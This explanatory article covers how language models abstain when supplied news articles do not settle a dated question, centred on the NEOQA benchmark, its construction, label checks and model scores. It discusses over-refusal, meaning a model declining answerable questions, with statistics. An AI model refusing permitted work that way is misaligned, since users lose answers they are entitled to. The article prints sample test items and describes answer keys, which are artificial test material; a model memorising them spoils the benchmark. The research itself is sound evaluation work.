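# Abstention by language models when news articles do not settle a dated question

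## A dated question, a set of news articles and the choice to abstain

In research on language models, abstention usually means declining to answer a question because the evidence does not settle it. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn patterns from very large amounts of text and write text in reply to a question or an instruction. People ask them about current events, and news coverage often leaves such questions open, because the deciding report does not exist yet or the model does not have it. To see how models behave in that situation, researchers give a model news articles, sometimes more than a hundred, and a question with a date attached, and let it choose "Unanswerable" instead of an answer. *Twin Worlds* (2026), a paper on reasoning from supplied evidence, names two grounds for abstaining: the limits of a model's knowledge and the limits of the available evidence,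 which are the focus of tests with news articles.

### Inputs, output and outcomes

Each test item gives the model a question, a question date, a set of news articles (the evidence set) and a list of answer options that includes "Unanswerable". The question date is the day on which the question is assumed to be asked, and only evidence available by then counts. The articles may come from the test's makers or from a search. The model picks one option, so it either answers or abstains. *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (2026) uses this layout, with a publication date on every article, as does *NEOQA* (Glockner, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of fictional news events. In *NEOQA*, five of the seven options are distractors, which are wrong answers that look plausible.

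In both tests, the model must choose "Unanswerable" if it cannot answer "with certainty" from the articles. The workable reading of this rule is that the articles, taken as true, must rule out all but one answer. A literal reading would exclude nearly every answer, since newspapers make mistakes. Evidence is sufficient if it meets the task's standard without guessing or outside knowledge.

Whether a text is sufficient to answer a question depends on the text as much as on the question. In *Explainable Semantic Text Relations*, Aperstein, Gottlib and colleagues (2025) compare two texts by the sets of questions each can be used to answer. Removing information from a text removes questions from its set. Moving a question's date back by a week has a similar effect, because that week's articles no longer count as evidence.

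Evidence is either sufficient or insufficient, and the model either answers or abstains, which gives four outcomes:

| | The model answers | The model abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence is sufficient | Appropriate answer | Over-refusal |
| Evidence is insufficient | Over-confident answering | Appropriate abstention |

The two possible errors are over-confident answering and over-refusal. *RankJudge* (2026), a generator of test conversations, lists over-refusal as a chatbot flaw, in which the chatbot says it lacks information although the reference material clearly contains the answer. The rate of either error means little on its own, because a model can avoid over-confident answers by always abstaining, or over-refusals by always answering.

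The table groups correct and incorrect answers to answerable questions together, although a model that rightly decides to answer can still pick the wrong answer. *Know Your Limits*, a survey of abstention research by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), separates them for this reason and so uses five cells. When the model should abstain, the survey counts any answer as an error, which by the same logic includes a lucky guess.

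### An invented example: has the bridge reopened?

In this fictional example, someone asks on 14 March whether a river bridge has reopened after repairs. The evidence set has two articles. In the first, dated 2 March, the town council announces plans to reopen the bridge on 12 March. In the second, dated 9 March, engineers report a fault in a new bearing, and the council gives no new date. The answer options are "Yes", "No", "Probably not" and "Unanswerable".

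The basis for answering "yes" is the plan, which is evidence of an intention. The later article gives a specific reason to doubt that the council carried out the plan, and neither article reports a reopening.

The articles do not establish that the answer is "no" either, because neither reports a delay, although the fault makes one likely. The engineers may have fixed the bearing in a day, and the council may have kept to 12 March. The evidence also stops on 9 March, five days before the question date, and the lack of reports about those days does not show that the answer is "no". *Do Answers to Boolean Questions Need Explanations?* (2021) contains a real example of missing evidence, in which the question whether US Nintendo 64 games work in Australia is paired with a passage that never mentions Australia. The study's annotators looked only at questions already labelled yes or no in two datasets,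 and found 9% of the questions from one and 13% from the other unanswerable.

A "No" needs evidence that rules out a "Yes". When Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) built *FEVER*, a fact-checking dataset, they had to tell annotators what counts as refuting a claim. A sentence describing Shakira as a Colombian singer does not refute the claim that she is Canadian, because a person can hold two citizenships, but a sentence giving someone's birthplace refutes a claim that names a different one, because a person has only one. Similarly, the bridge could have a faulty bearing on 9 March and be open on 14 March. "No" would be right if a third article, dated 14 March, reported that the bridge was still shut.

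The model cannot rely on having every local report up to 14 March. If it could, the lack of any report of a reopening would be some evidence that none had happened, since the paper would surely have reported it.

"Probably not" is still an answer, although it seems modest and may be a good bet. The articles contain no repair time and no record of how often this council misses its dates, so the "probably" must come from elsewhere, presumably from general knowledge of bridges and councils. A driver planning a journey may well find "Probably not" more useful than "Unanswerable", but the task is to report what the articles establish, and they do not establish even a probability. "Unanswerable" is therefore the right choice, even if the bridge did reopen on 12 March.

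### Four reasons why evidence fails to settle a question

The bridge question is open because of timing. Evidence can also be insufficient for other reasons, which are worth distinguishing because they have different remedies.

Sometimes a question can't be answered because a needed fact is missing. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 20 datasets for testing abstention, gives the example of a dog owner who asks how much prednisone to give at 5 mg per kg but leaves out the dog's weight. In a news test, the missing fact may well be in an article that the model does not have. Adding that article would make the question answerable.

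A question can also have a false premise, an assumption that the evidence contradicts. In *When Silence Is Golden*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) report that they asked GPT-4o who the actress Anna Karina's spouse was from 1966 to 1967, and it answered "Pierre Fabre". Karina had divorced in 1965 and had no spouse in those years. Only the dates make the premise false, since the same question about 1963 has an answer. Further articles will not help with such a question, because the evidence already shows that the premise is false. When the answer must come from a fixed list, "Unanswerable" is usually the closest option.

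Other questions ask for more detail than anyone reported. In one item by Glockner and colleagues, the articles report that a blogger doubted whether a certification programme would be robust enough, and the question is what she doubted about its ability to address exploitative labour practices. No article discusses labour practices, although the matching subject makes the answer seem close at hand. Real news has the same gaps. *CruxBench* (2026), which settles questions by searching news reports, includes a question on whether the revenue of a business called Phantom would exceed $200,000 on a particular day. Live dashboards show such figures at the time, but news sources do not archive daily values. *CruxBench* examined 50 questions that it could not resolve and attributed half of the failures to unavailable data. A more detailed source, if one exists, would settle such questions.

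Finally, the event may not have happened by the question date, or it may have happened but gone unreported. The two cases can look the same in the articles. According to *Abstain-R1* (2026), the unanswerable questions in an older dataset, SelfAware, include some that call for imagining the future, along with philosophical questions and matters of taste. Many of those will stay open indefinitely, but a question about a scheduled event in the news normally gets an answer. The bridge question, for example, has no answer on 14 March but may have one on 15 March.

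These categories overlap. The bridge example could also go under missing facts, and Kirichenko and colleagues warn that their six scenarios for abstaining are not mutually exclusive.

A model may also abstain because it failed to work out the answer, which is not one of the four reasons. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, separate "data uncertainty", where the question is ambiguous or lacks information, from "model uncertainty", where an answer exists but the model cannot reach it. They asked 18 models to tell the two apart. On questions that demand factual knowledge, Gemini 3 Flash scored 72.0 out of 100 at recognising data uncertainty and 29.0 at recognising model uncertainty. The models had no articles to read, so these scores do not carry over directly to a news test. But the confusion would still matter there, because a model that has both of the articles it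 needs, fails to combine them and picks "Unanswerable" has over-refused.

### Refusals, hedges, memory and confidence

Wen and colleagues count a chatbot's refusal to explain how to build a weapon as abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues classify it separately, as a refusal on grounds of policy or safety. Tests with news articles use the narrower sense of abstention, in which the model withholds an answer because the articles do not settle the question rather than because the answer could cause harm.

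Abstaining for lack of knowledge and refusing for safety may be less separate inside a model than their definitions suggest. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, wrote 213 sets of four matched prompts: one about something the model cannot know, one that it should refuse as unsafe, and a harmless, answerable twin for each. In six models, they measured how internal activity shifted between each refused prompt and its twin. The two shifts pointed in similar directions, with a similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they agreed most (1 would mean identical). A simple classifier trained to detect safety refusals also detected refusals for lack of knowledge, with 80 to 86% accuracy. A classifier trained on refusals for lack of knowledge detected safety refusals with only 58 to 63% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.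 It is plausible, then, that training a model to refuse harmful requests also changes how readily it abstains on harmless ones. The experiment does not test this for news, since its unknowable prompts mostly concerned things that do not exist and came without any articles.

A hedged answer includes a reservation, such as "The bridge has probably not reopened, but I can't confirm it." Wen and colleagues call such mixed replies partial abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues count expressed uncertainty or caveats as abstaining, and the judging instructions in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) allow a reply that answers the question to count as an abstention if it has enough caveats. In a multiple-choice test, the model abstains only by picking "Unanswerable". The sentence about the bridge could therefore count as an abstention in a chat, while the matching option,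 "Probably not", counts as over-confident answering on the test.

Parametric knowledge is what a model learned in training, as opposed to what it reads in the evidence set. The name comes from the parameters, the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. A model whose training text covered the bridge's reopening might correctly answer "Yes" from memory, with no support from the two articles. Glockner and colleagues used fictional events to prevent this, after finding that GPT-4 Turbo, when given no articles, did better on older questions from RealTime QA, a series of weekly news quizzes, than on recent ones.

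Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and how often the answer is right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance of rain. Checking this requires many confidence figures and their outcomes, and a choice of "Unanswerable" gives no figure. Calibration and abstention are related, since in a common method that Wen and colleagues describe, a system estimates its confidence in an answer and abstains when the estimate falls below a cut-off. But someone who says "probably not" about many delayed bridges, and is right as often as she expects to be, is well calibrated and would still fail every one of those items in a test of sufficient evidence. Ren and colleagues similarly say that their benchmark evaluates whether models attribute uncertainty to the right source, and not how well calibrated they are.

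### Earlier tests: SQuAD 2.0 and FEVER

Abstention became a common part of reading tests with SQuAD 2.0. Every question in the original Stanford Question Answering Dataset had an answer in its paragraph, so a system could do well by selecting the phrase that looked most related. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) added 53,775 questions that the paragraphs do not answer. Crowdworkers wrote them to fit the topic and made sure that each paragraph contained a plausible wrong answer. For example, one question is what a 1937 treaty was called, and the paragraph mentions the treaty without naming it but separately names the Bald Eagle Protection Act. The best system scored 66.3 on F1, a measure of overlap with the correct answer, against 89.5 for people and 48.9 for a program that always abstained. Roughly half of all wrong answers to the unanswerable questions, from both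 people and machines, were the plausible ones that the crowdworkers had identified. Earlier datasets also had unanswerable questions, but many were easy to spot. SQuAD 2.0 did not date its questions. Annotators judged each one on a single fixed paragraph, so whether it could be answered did not change over time. NewsQA, an earlier test, used news articles, and 9.5% of its questions had no answer in the article, but the final dataset excludes them.

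FEVER brought the same choice to fact-checking. Annotators derived 185,445 claims from Wikipedia sentences, often altering the meaning, and in a separate step labelled each claim "Supported", "Refuted" or "NotEnoughInfo". Unlike SQuAD 2.0, FEVER required systems to distinguish claims that the evidence contradicts from claims that it leaves open, and to find the evidence themselves. The labelling was not easy for people, whose agreement on claims that five annotators checked was 0.68 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best system that Thorne and colleagues built chose the right label 50.91% of the time, and 31.87% when it also had to produce the right evidence. FEVER uses a single copy of Wikipedia, from June 2017, and its guidelines describe the procedure as "time-insensitive". "Neil Armstrong is an astronaut" counts as supported although Armstrong is dead. Annotators took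 time into account only when the claim named a time, so "Neil Armstrong was an astronaut in 2013" counts as refuted. A claim in FEVER can mention a date, as a question in SQuAD 2.0 can, but no claim is posed on a particular date, and neither dataset has items whose correct label changes when a new article comes out.

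## How test questions are built so that "Unanswerable" is the right answer

To test abstention, researchers need questions that they know the evidence is insufficient to answer. They can take a question about real news and remove the article that contains the answer, but a model that learned the news in training may still answer correctly. Glockner and colleagues illustrate this with a question from HotpotQA, an older dataset, which asks how far the parish containing a house called Shenley Hall is from central London. The answer needs two facts, the parish and its distance from London. If a model receives only a text with the distance, a correct answer does not show whether the model already knew where Shenley Hall is or assumed that the only distance in the text was the one wanted.

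GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, answered 2,208 questions from RealTime QA without articles and did better on the older ones. The quizzes ran from June 2022 to September 2024, and the model's training data officially ended in December 2023. Accuracy fell sharply around March 2023, several months before that, perhaps because the training data covered some sources only up to an earlier date. The later quizzes may also have been harder, so memory might not explain the whole decline. Even on news from after its training, the model beat the 25% expected from guessing among four options, probably because common sense rules some options out.

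The problem also arises outside news. *RepLiQA* (Monteiro, Noël and colleagues, 2024) reports that the models tested on TriviaQA, a dataset based on public sources such as Wikipedia, did about as well without the reference documents as with them. A test on such material can show that a model has the right answer, but it can hardly show that the model read the documents.

### Fictional events, facts and articles

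*NEOQA* avoids the problem by using invented news. GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, wrote all of it, starting from one-sentence summaries of possible events. Glockner and colleagues sampled 15 summaries at random, and the model turned each into a timeline of ten dated events. In one timeline, a dessert restaurant called Amber Glaze Delights opens in the city of Alveris. A food blogger, Selvia Renek, questions how open the restaurant is about its suppliers, and a local committee later proposes an ethical certification programme for food businesses.

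For each of the 150 events, GPT-4o wrote an outline of 20 to 30 sentences, each stating one fact, for a total of 3,174 facts. The program that ran the process looked up each invented name in Wikipedia and had GPT-4o replace any that matched. Because GPT-4o could still retell a real scandal with the names changed, it also wrote three mutually exclusive continuations before each new event, and the program picked one at random. In one unused continuation, the restaurant suspended its business for an internal audit. Common sense and the laws of physics still hold in these timelines, so a model can use its general knowledge of how the world works.

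The articles come from four imaginary newspapers, which are sensational, objective, progressive and conservative in style. Each newspaper has three articles on each event, each based on its own set of selected facts, which makes 12 articles per event and 1,800 in all. An article reports about six facts on average, and a fact appears in three or four articles. GPT-4o then revised every draft twice, once to remove or hedge claims that went beyond the selected facts and once to add any selected facts the draft had left out.

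This produces a record of which facts each article contains. The record could be wrong, so a separate model, trained to judge whether one text follows from another, compared every article with every fact in its timeline. It found the expected fact in 98.1% of cases and confirmed an expected absence in 92.2%. It gave no usable verdict on most of the remaining absences, and it found a fact that should have been absent in only 0.5% of cases. Glockner and colleagues excluded articles from the test items when the check and the record conflicted.

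For each answerable question, GPT-4o chose two facts from one or two events. It then wrote a question that requires both facts, along with the correct answer and five distractors. The question date is the date of the later event.

### The four question types

Time-span questions ask how long passed between two points in time, which the model must work out from different facts. Multi-hop questions require combining facts stated in different places. In *NEOQA*, one of these facts is a bridge fact, which identifies the person or thing that the question describes but does not name. GPT-4o made the other two types by altering multi-hop questions so that no set of articles could answer them. The table gives a shortened example of each type and the number of test items. These items come from 12 of the 15 timelines, and Glockner and colleagues kept the other three for choosing prompts.

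| Question type | Example, shortened | Answerable items | Unanswerable items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-span | How many days passed between the committee's announcement of a public forum and the forum itself? | 532 | 1,063 |
| Multi-hop | What did the author of the exposé linked to #SourcingScandal question about the certification programme? | 625 | 1,239 |
| False premise | What did that author question about the programme's cost? | 0 | 1,250 |
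| Uncertain specificity | What did that author question about the programme's ability to address exploitative labour practices? | 0 | 1,250 |
| Total | | 1,157 | 4,802 |

For a false premise, GPT-4o was instructed to contradict one detail of the evidence in a way that is easy to miss, for instance by changing only a person's surname. For uncertain specificity, it added a detail that no fact in the timeline confirms or contradicts, as in changing "a car" to "an old sedan".

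The two types are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. The example about cost is meant to contradict the articles, in which Renek doubts whether the programme will be robust enough, but she could also have doubted its cost without the articles reporting it. "Unanswerable" is the right answer either way, so the score is unaffected, although a comparison between the two types may be less informative than it seems.

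Altered questions can be harder than the originals because they keep the same answer options. One distractor in the Renek item is that the programme would burden smaller vendors with high costs, a worry that a caterer, Mariel Drentoff, raises in the articles. Once the question is altered to ask about cost, this distractor fits the wording better than the original answer, and a model that loses track of who said what will probably choose it.

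### Removing a fact from the evidence

The time-span and multi-hop questions become unanswerable when a fact they need is missing. The original Renek question, for example, needs two articles. The April article identifies her as the author of the exposé, which is the bridge fact, and the July article reports her doubts about the programme. Without the April article, a reader cannot tell that the author of the exposé and the critic of the programme are the same person. Without the July article, a reader cannot tell what she doubted. In both cases the question and its seven options stay the same, but the right choice changes to "Unanswerable".

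Removing one article makes a question unanswerable only if no other article reports the same fact. In the main test, Glockner and colleagues therefore removed every article containing a fact needed for the answer and kept the rest. They did this for each needed fact in turn, so an answerable question usually produces two unanswerable items. Evidence sets with all the needed facts average 83 articles, about eight of them relevant, and sets with a fact removed average 74. These smaller sets still contain many articles about the same people and events.

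The related articles matter because insufficient evidence is easy to spot when it is empty or off the subject. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, trained small fact-checking models on scientific claims, some labelled "not enough information", and varied only how they built the evidence for the claims with that label. A model trained with a blank placeholder as the insufficient evidence recognised placeholders perfectly but failed on all 54 test examples in which the evidence was related to the claim but did not settle it. It labelled most of those claims as supported. A model trained with passages on unrelated subjects recognised only 22% of the 54. The experiment concerns training, whereas *NEOQA* only tests models, but it shows that a model can score high on blank or irrelevant evidence and still fail completely on evidence like *NEOQA*'s.

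Because the same multi-hop or time-span question appears with different evidence, a model cannot tell from the wording whether to abstain. It could, in principle, learn to tell from the wording of the altered questions, which are unanswerable whatever the articles report. Glockner and colleagues therefore advise against training models on *NEOQA*, because a model might pick up the question writer's habits instead of learning to check the evidence.

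### How reliable the labels are

GPT-4o wrote the questions with the whole story so far as input, so a question could depend on more than the two facts selected for it. To find such cases, Glockner and colleagues gave each question back to GPT-4o with only those two facts. They discarded 1,122 of the 2,639 time-span and multi-hop questions (42.5%). For 926 of the discarded questions, the model failed to give the expected answer, nearly always because it judged the facts insufficient.

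The other 196 were time-span questions with the opposite fault. They stated information the model was supposed to find in the articles. GPT-4o had added assumptions to make vague dates precise, and some of these replaced the evidence. One question asked for the time between the end of a six-month period and the start of some field tests, and gave assumed start dates for both. It can be answered from those dates alone, so removing the articles would not make it unanswerable.

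The filter was strict, but the same model wrote and checked the questions, so a misunderstanding will pass if the model repeats it when checking. The filter also favours questions that GPT-4o finds easy to answer from perfect evidence. *Investigating Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems on Unanswerable, Uncheatable, Realistic, Multi-hop Queries* (2025), which tests systems that search for documents before answering, also uses a single model, Llama 3.3 70B, to generate and verify its questions.

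People checked a sample of 350 items, with three annotators on each. The majority agreed with the label on 94% of them, though with large differences between the types:

| Question type | Items checked | Majority matches the label | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop, with sufficient evidence | 100 | 100% | 0.71 |
| Time-span, with sufficient evidence | 50 | 98% | 0.55 |
| False premise | 100 | 93% | 0.39 |
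| Uncertain specificity | 100 | 87% | 0.39 |
| All | 350 | 94% | 0.52 |

Fleiss's kappa measures how much annotators agree beyond what chance would produce. If P is the proportion of pairs of judgements that agree and C is the proportion expected by chance, kappa is (P − C) / (1 − C). The overall kappa, 0.516 before rounding, is about halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

Kappa can make agreement look worse than it is when one answer is nearly always right. If annotators chose "Unanswerable" in 85% of their judgements on the false-premise items, two of them would agree by chance about 75% of the time, and a kappa of 0.39 would mean that they agreed about 84% of the time. They would still disagree about 16% of the time, which is a lot for a choice between two options.

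The 94% is a better guide than kappa to the highest score to expect, because it compares people's verdicts with the labels that decide the score. If the majority was right wherever it disagreed with the label, a perfect reader would get about 94% on a sample like this one, and only 87% on uncertain specificity. At the same rates, about 250 of the 2,500 altered questions in the test would have a wrong or doubtful label. These figures are rough. With 100 items checked, the true rate of disagreement with the label for uncertain specificity could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 21%. The low kappa indicates that the doubtful items are not all simple mistakes, because careful people disagree on some of them about whether an extra detail in the question matters. A model that scored 97% would probably be matching GPT-4o's judgement on such items, and a gap of two or three points between models at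 that level would mean little. The models Glockner and colleagues tested scored far lower, so bad labels explain only a small part of their errors.

The 94% is also not a human score on the test, because the annotators had a much easier task than the models. For an answerable question, they read two relevant articles, whereas a model gets 83 articles on average, and chose between the correct answer, one distractor and an option for neither. For an altered question, they read only the two relevant sentences and chose between the original answer and "Unanswerable". Each answer also came with a justification written by the language model, and the justification for "Unanswerable" described the mismatch that a model taking the test has to find for itself. Nobody has reported how well people do with the full set of articles.

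The largest gap in the checks is that annotators saw none of the 2,302 items with a fact removed, which make up almost half of the unanswerable items. The labels for these items rest on the record of facts, the automatic comparison with the articles, and an instruction to GPT-4o to write questions that no other fact could answer. The labels are probably right in most cases, but they are inferred. People can check such labels directly. In *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022) removed sentences and parts of sentences from the evidence for claims and asked annotators whether the missing part was important. In a study by Qiu and colleagues, two annotators reviewed 250 examples that an automatic rule had picked out as insufficient, and 10.8% were actually supported, refuted, ambiguous or invalid.

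### What the control costs

Using fictional events prevents a model from recalling the answer, but it can still guess well. Glockner and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo 250 of their questions with four answer options, but without the articles or the "Unanswerable" option. It got 24.4% of the time-span questions right, which is chance level, but 53.6% of the multi-hop questions. They found no obvious clues in the wording and suspect that text written by one OpenAI model is predictable to another. Some options also seem easy to eliminate. For example, one question asks which problem, raised by a clinic administrator, a data-sharing app could reduce. Three options are about privacy or encryption, and the correct one is about delays in locating norovirus outbreaks. Good guesses may therefore inflate scores on answerable questions, though they rightly count as errors on unanswerable ones.

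People can write the fictional documents instead. For *RepLiQA*, Monteiro and colleagues hired a company whose 80 to 90 writers invented almost 18,000 documents, including news articles, while other workers wrote five questions about each. The question writers saw only an automatic summary of the document, so some of their questions had no answer in the full text. Another group of workers marked those questions as unanswerable, and they make up about 20% of the 89,770 questions. Using human writers avoids testing a model on another model's prose. However, this method gives researchers less control, because no list of facts connects the questions to the documents, and they cannot remove one fact and ask the same question again.

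Fictional news is also unfamiliar to a model only until the model trains on it. To delay this, Monteiro and colleagues released their questions in five parts over a year. Glockner and colleagues published *NEOQA* encrypted, along with the key, which keeps the text out of automatic collections of web pages but does not stop anyone who wants to train on it.

Other limitations arise because the invented world is tidier than the real one. The articles are in English and mostly about local affairs, since the instructions discouraged stories of national or global importance. All the articles on an event draw on one outline, whereas real newspapers make errors, correct them and contradict one another. GPT-4o may have accidentally introduced contradictions between events, but these are not labelled. *NEOQA* also has no question type for events that are still to come, such as the reopening of the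 bridge in the invented example. The nearest equivalent is a question asked without the article that would settle it. Four in five test items are unanswerable, which should not be taken as typical of the questions people ask about the news.

These drawbacks seem acceptable for testing whether a model can detect that a particular fact is missing, because with real news one can rarely be sure that it is. They matter more if the aim is to predict how a news assistant will behave. *NEOQA* has no retrieval step, so the model is given its articles and cannot look for others. An assistant with a search tool can also search again instead of answering or abstaining, and this is often the best choice when the deciding article exists.

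## What models do when a needed fact is missing from the articles

Glockner and colleagues tested models on multi-hop questions in *NEOQA*. The models usually found the answer when the articles contained every needed fact, but they also usually answered when one was missing. Qwen2.5 32B, which had the best overall score, got 79.4% of the answerable multi-hop questions right but abstained on only 41.7% of the multi-hop questions with a fact removed.

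The main experiment tested seven freely available models, four from Microsoft's Phi-3 family and three from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, all small compared with commercial chatbots. Each item came with the available articles up to the question date, as many as 120, in random order. Glockner and colleagues wrote five versions of the instructions and gave each model the one that had worked best for it on three timelines set aside for that choice. They tested GPT-4 Turbo on only a random sample of 499 items, because of the cost and because another OpenAI model had generated the data.

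The table gives the percentage of items on which each model chose the right option. The right option is "Unanswerable" for every type of item except the two answerable ones. Random guessing among the seven options would score 14.3% in every column.

| Model | Multi-hop, answerable | Multi-hop, fact missing | Time-span, answerable | Time-span, fact missing | False premise | Uncertain specificity |
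|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 mini | 79.8 | 3.1 | 21.0 | 27.4 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Phi-3 small | 80.5 | 10.2 | 34.8 | 39.5 | 8.2 | 4.5 |
| Phi-3 medium | 79.7 | 16.6 | 53.8 | 17.1 | 8.3 | 5.5 |
| Phi-3.5 MoE | 82.9 | 16.5 | 44.7 | 54.3 | 13.4 | 6.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 67.5 | 26.7 | 42.9 | 23.1 | 16.2 | 21.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 76.3 | 44.9 | 66.0 | 41.0 | 42.8 | 32.7 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 79.4 | 41.7 | 67.3 | 62.1 | 38.6 | 26.7 |
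| GPT-4 Turbo (sample) | 88 | 25.3 | 84 | 58 | 15 | 15 |

The models have similar accuracy on answerable multi-hop questions but abstain at very different rates when a needed fact is missing. Phi-3 medium and Qwen2.5 32B answered 79.7% and 79.4% of the answerable questions correctly, so a test without unanswerable items would rate them about equally. With a fact missing, Phi-3 medium abstained on 16.6% of the items and Qwen2.5 32B on 41.7%. Phi-3 mini chose "Unanswerable" for about 1% of the altered questions, far less often than random guessing would.

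GPT-4 Turbo was the best at answering but abstained less often than the two larger Qwen2.5 models on every question type except time-span questions. Its ADTScore, the harmonic mean of its accuracy on answerable and on unanswerable items, was 42.4, compared with 53.2 for Qwen2.5 32B. The sample probably had only about 50 answerable multi-hop items and 100 with a fact missing, so these percentages could be off by eight or nine points, which is much too little to explain the gap between 88% and 25.3%.

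Scores on answerable questions count wrong answers and over-refusals together. Qwen2.5 32B failed on 20.6% of the answerable multi-hop questions, so it over-refused on at most that share. It failed to abstain on 58.3% of the multi-hop questions with a missing fact. Formatting problems do not explain these failures, since 99.2% of the seven models' replies contained a readable choice.

### The Renek question with each fact removed

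The item about the fictional food blogger Selvia Renek shows what can go wrong. The question is what the #SourcingScandal exposé's author questioned about the certification programme, and the right answer is whether it would be robust enough to address systemic issues. The five distractors mention unannounced inspections, a public database of vendors, renewable energy, high costs for smaller vendors and a mentorship initiative.

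The model must first identify Renek from the April article, then find her doubts in a July article. Another July article covers a meeting about the programme, where the caterer Mariel Drentoff worried about the cost of audits and a guild representative proposed a mentorship initiative.

If the July article about Renek is missing, a reader can still work out that the question is about her, but no article reports her view of the programme. Two of the distractors match things that other people said at the meeting. A model that searches for any criticism of the programme, instead of Renek's, will probably choose the high costs. When the fact containing the answer was missing, most of each model's errors came from choosing a distractor (52.9% to 77.9%, depending on the model).

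Now suppose that the April article is missing instead. The first step fails because the reader does not know who wrote the exposé. The second step still seems to work, because an article reports a blogger's published doubts about the programme and one option repeats them almost word for word. A model can pick that option without identifying who wrote the exposé. When only the bridge fact was missing, between 69.7% (Qwen2.5 7B) and 90.7% (Qwen2.5 14B) of a model's errors were the original answer, given as if nothing were missing.

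Models also abstained least often in this second situation. They abstained most often when both facts were missing, which happened in 124 items because the same articles had contained both.

### Why a missing bridge fact is harder to notice

When the answer is missing from the articles, a search for it finds nothing or finds a statement by someone else. The search still succeeds when the only missing fact is the bridge fact, which establishes that the person in the article fits the description in the question. To abstain in that case, a model has to check for this fact separately, even though it already has a good answer.

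In some items, the description hardly seems to affect the answer. *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* reproduces a *NEOQA* question about a health app called Viroscope. The question asks which process confirmed that the app complied with data protection standards, according to the person who expressed regret over delays in a place called Norhaven. In one article, Dr Elara Tovrin describes an independent security audit that confirmed compliance. A later article reports that Tovrin regretted the delay. Without the later article, readers cannot tell whether Tovrin is the person described in the question, but most would probably still answer "the audit" because it is the obvious process of that kind.

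Time-span questions allow a similar shortcut. When a fact was missing, the larger Qwen2.5 models and Phi-3.5 MoE often gave the answer that would have been right if the articles had included it. Glockner and colleagues suspect that a model can guess the time between two events without checking that they are the events in the question.

Another possible explanation is that the options are guessable. GPT-4 Turbo got 53.6% of multi-hop questions right with four options and no articles, so a model that lacks the bridge fact might give the original answer because it looks most likely, whatever the articles contain. Some of these correct answers are hard to explain by common sense. One question asks for a percentage increase in voter turnout, with 15%, 28%, 35% and 45% as the options.

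When the answer itself was missing from the articles, the original answer still made up 22% to 47% of the models' errors. Blind choice among the six options other than "Unanswerable" would give about 17%, so the options seem somewhat guessable for these models too. But the share rose to between 70% and 91% when the answer was in the articles and only the bridge fact was missing. Guessing can explain part of that share, and the text of the articles probably explains most of the rest.

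Glockner and colleagues also asked whether a model that answers a question correctly is more or less likely to abstain on its unanswerable versions. They measured this with the phi coefficient, a correlation between two yes-or-no outcomes that runs from −1 to 1. For Qwen2.5 32B it was −0.374 when the bridge fact was missing, −0.217 for false premises and −0.250 for uncertain specificity, so the model abstained less often on the unanswerable versions of questions it had answered correctly. The figures for Qwen2.5 14B were very similar. The other five models had weaker associations in the same direction, and for the two smallest Phi-3 models some were too weak to distinguish from chance.

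This pattern holds across questions within one model and does not mean that better models abstain less. The association is clearly negative only where the passage with the answer is still in the articles. When the answer is missing, it is close to zero (0.010 for Qwen2.5 32B). The simplest reading is that the model finds the passage and gives the same answer whether or not the question fits it. If certain questions instead made a model abstain whatever the evidence, that would lower its score on the complete version and raise it on the incomplete one, but the association should then also be negative when the answer is missing.

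### Is a correct guess an error?

Renek did write the exposé, so a model that gives her view without the April article gives an answer that is true in the fictional world, while a model that attributes Drentoff's worry about costs to the exposé's author gives a false one. A user might care a lot about this difference. Glockner and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers consider shortcuts an efficient way to reason.

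However, the articles do not establish that the model's guess is true. If Drentoff had written the exposé, the two July articles could have read the same, and the same shortcut would have led to a wrong answer. The guess is guaranteed to be right in *NEOQA* because the items start from answerable questions. With real news, such a guess can be wrong, particularly on subjects where several people have criticised the same thing.

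A more recent experiment, *REALHOP* (Tao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), varies the number of candidates. It took questions from three standard multi-hop datasets and deleted the evidence for one step at a time. It tested DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max, all from 2026. On questions they had first answered correctly, the models still gave the right answer after 73% to 83% of the deletions, depending on the dataset. Deleting a similar amount of unrelated text made almost no difference to accuracy. Memory may explain much of the models' success without the evidence, since these datasets rely on Wikipedia.

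Tao and colleagues then rebuilt a set of 73 questions in stages. With the original wording, the models still gave the right answer after 77% of the deletions. This fell to 42% when the researchers replaced the names with invented ones and split some of the facts into two statements, and to 9% when they also added rival chains of facts, each leading to a different answer. For example, if the question is about a manuscript by someone's son, a rival chain describes a manuscript by the same person's nephew. So the models could often do without a step when there was only one candidate answer, but rarely when there were several.

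Training a model to abstain may not fully solve the problem. In *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA*, Sato, Tanaka and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen2.5 model on sets of passages that ranged from irrelevant to partial to sufficient. The trained model abstained on 93.4% of the insufficient sets, but on unanswerable questions from one of three datasets it did worse than a model trained by a rival method. They attribute this to passages that mention the right people but lack the bridge fact. That explanation fits the *NEOQA* results, but it is tentative because Sato and colleagues report their figures by dataset, not by type of missing fact.

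### The effect of extra articles

A model given two articles can easily determine that neither names the exposé's author, but with eighty more it has to check them all before concluding that the name is missing. Glockner and colleagues measured the effect of adding articles by giving models the same questions with 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80 irrelevant ones, 10,210 items in all. The irrelevant articles did not contain the facts needed, but they came from the same fictional story and often mentioned the same people.

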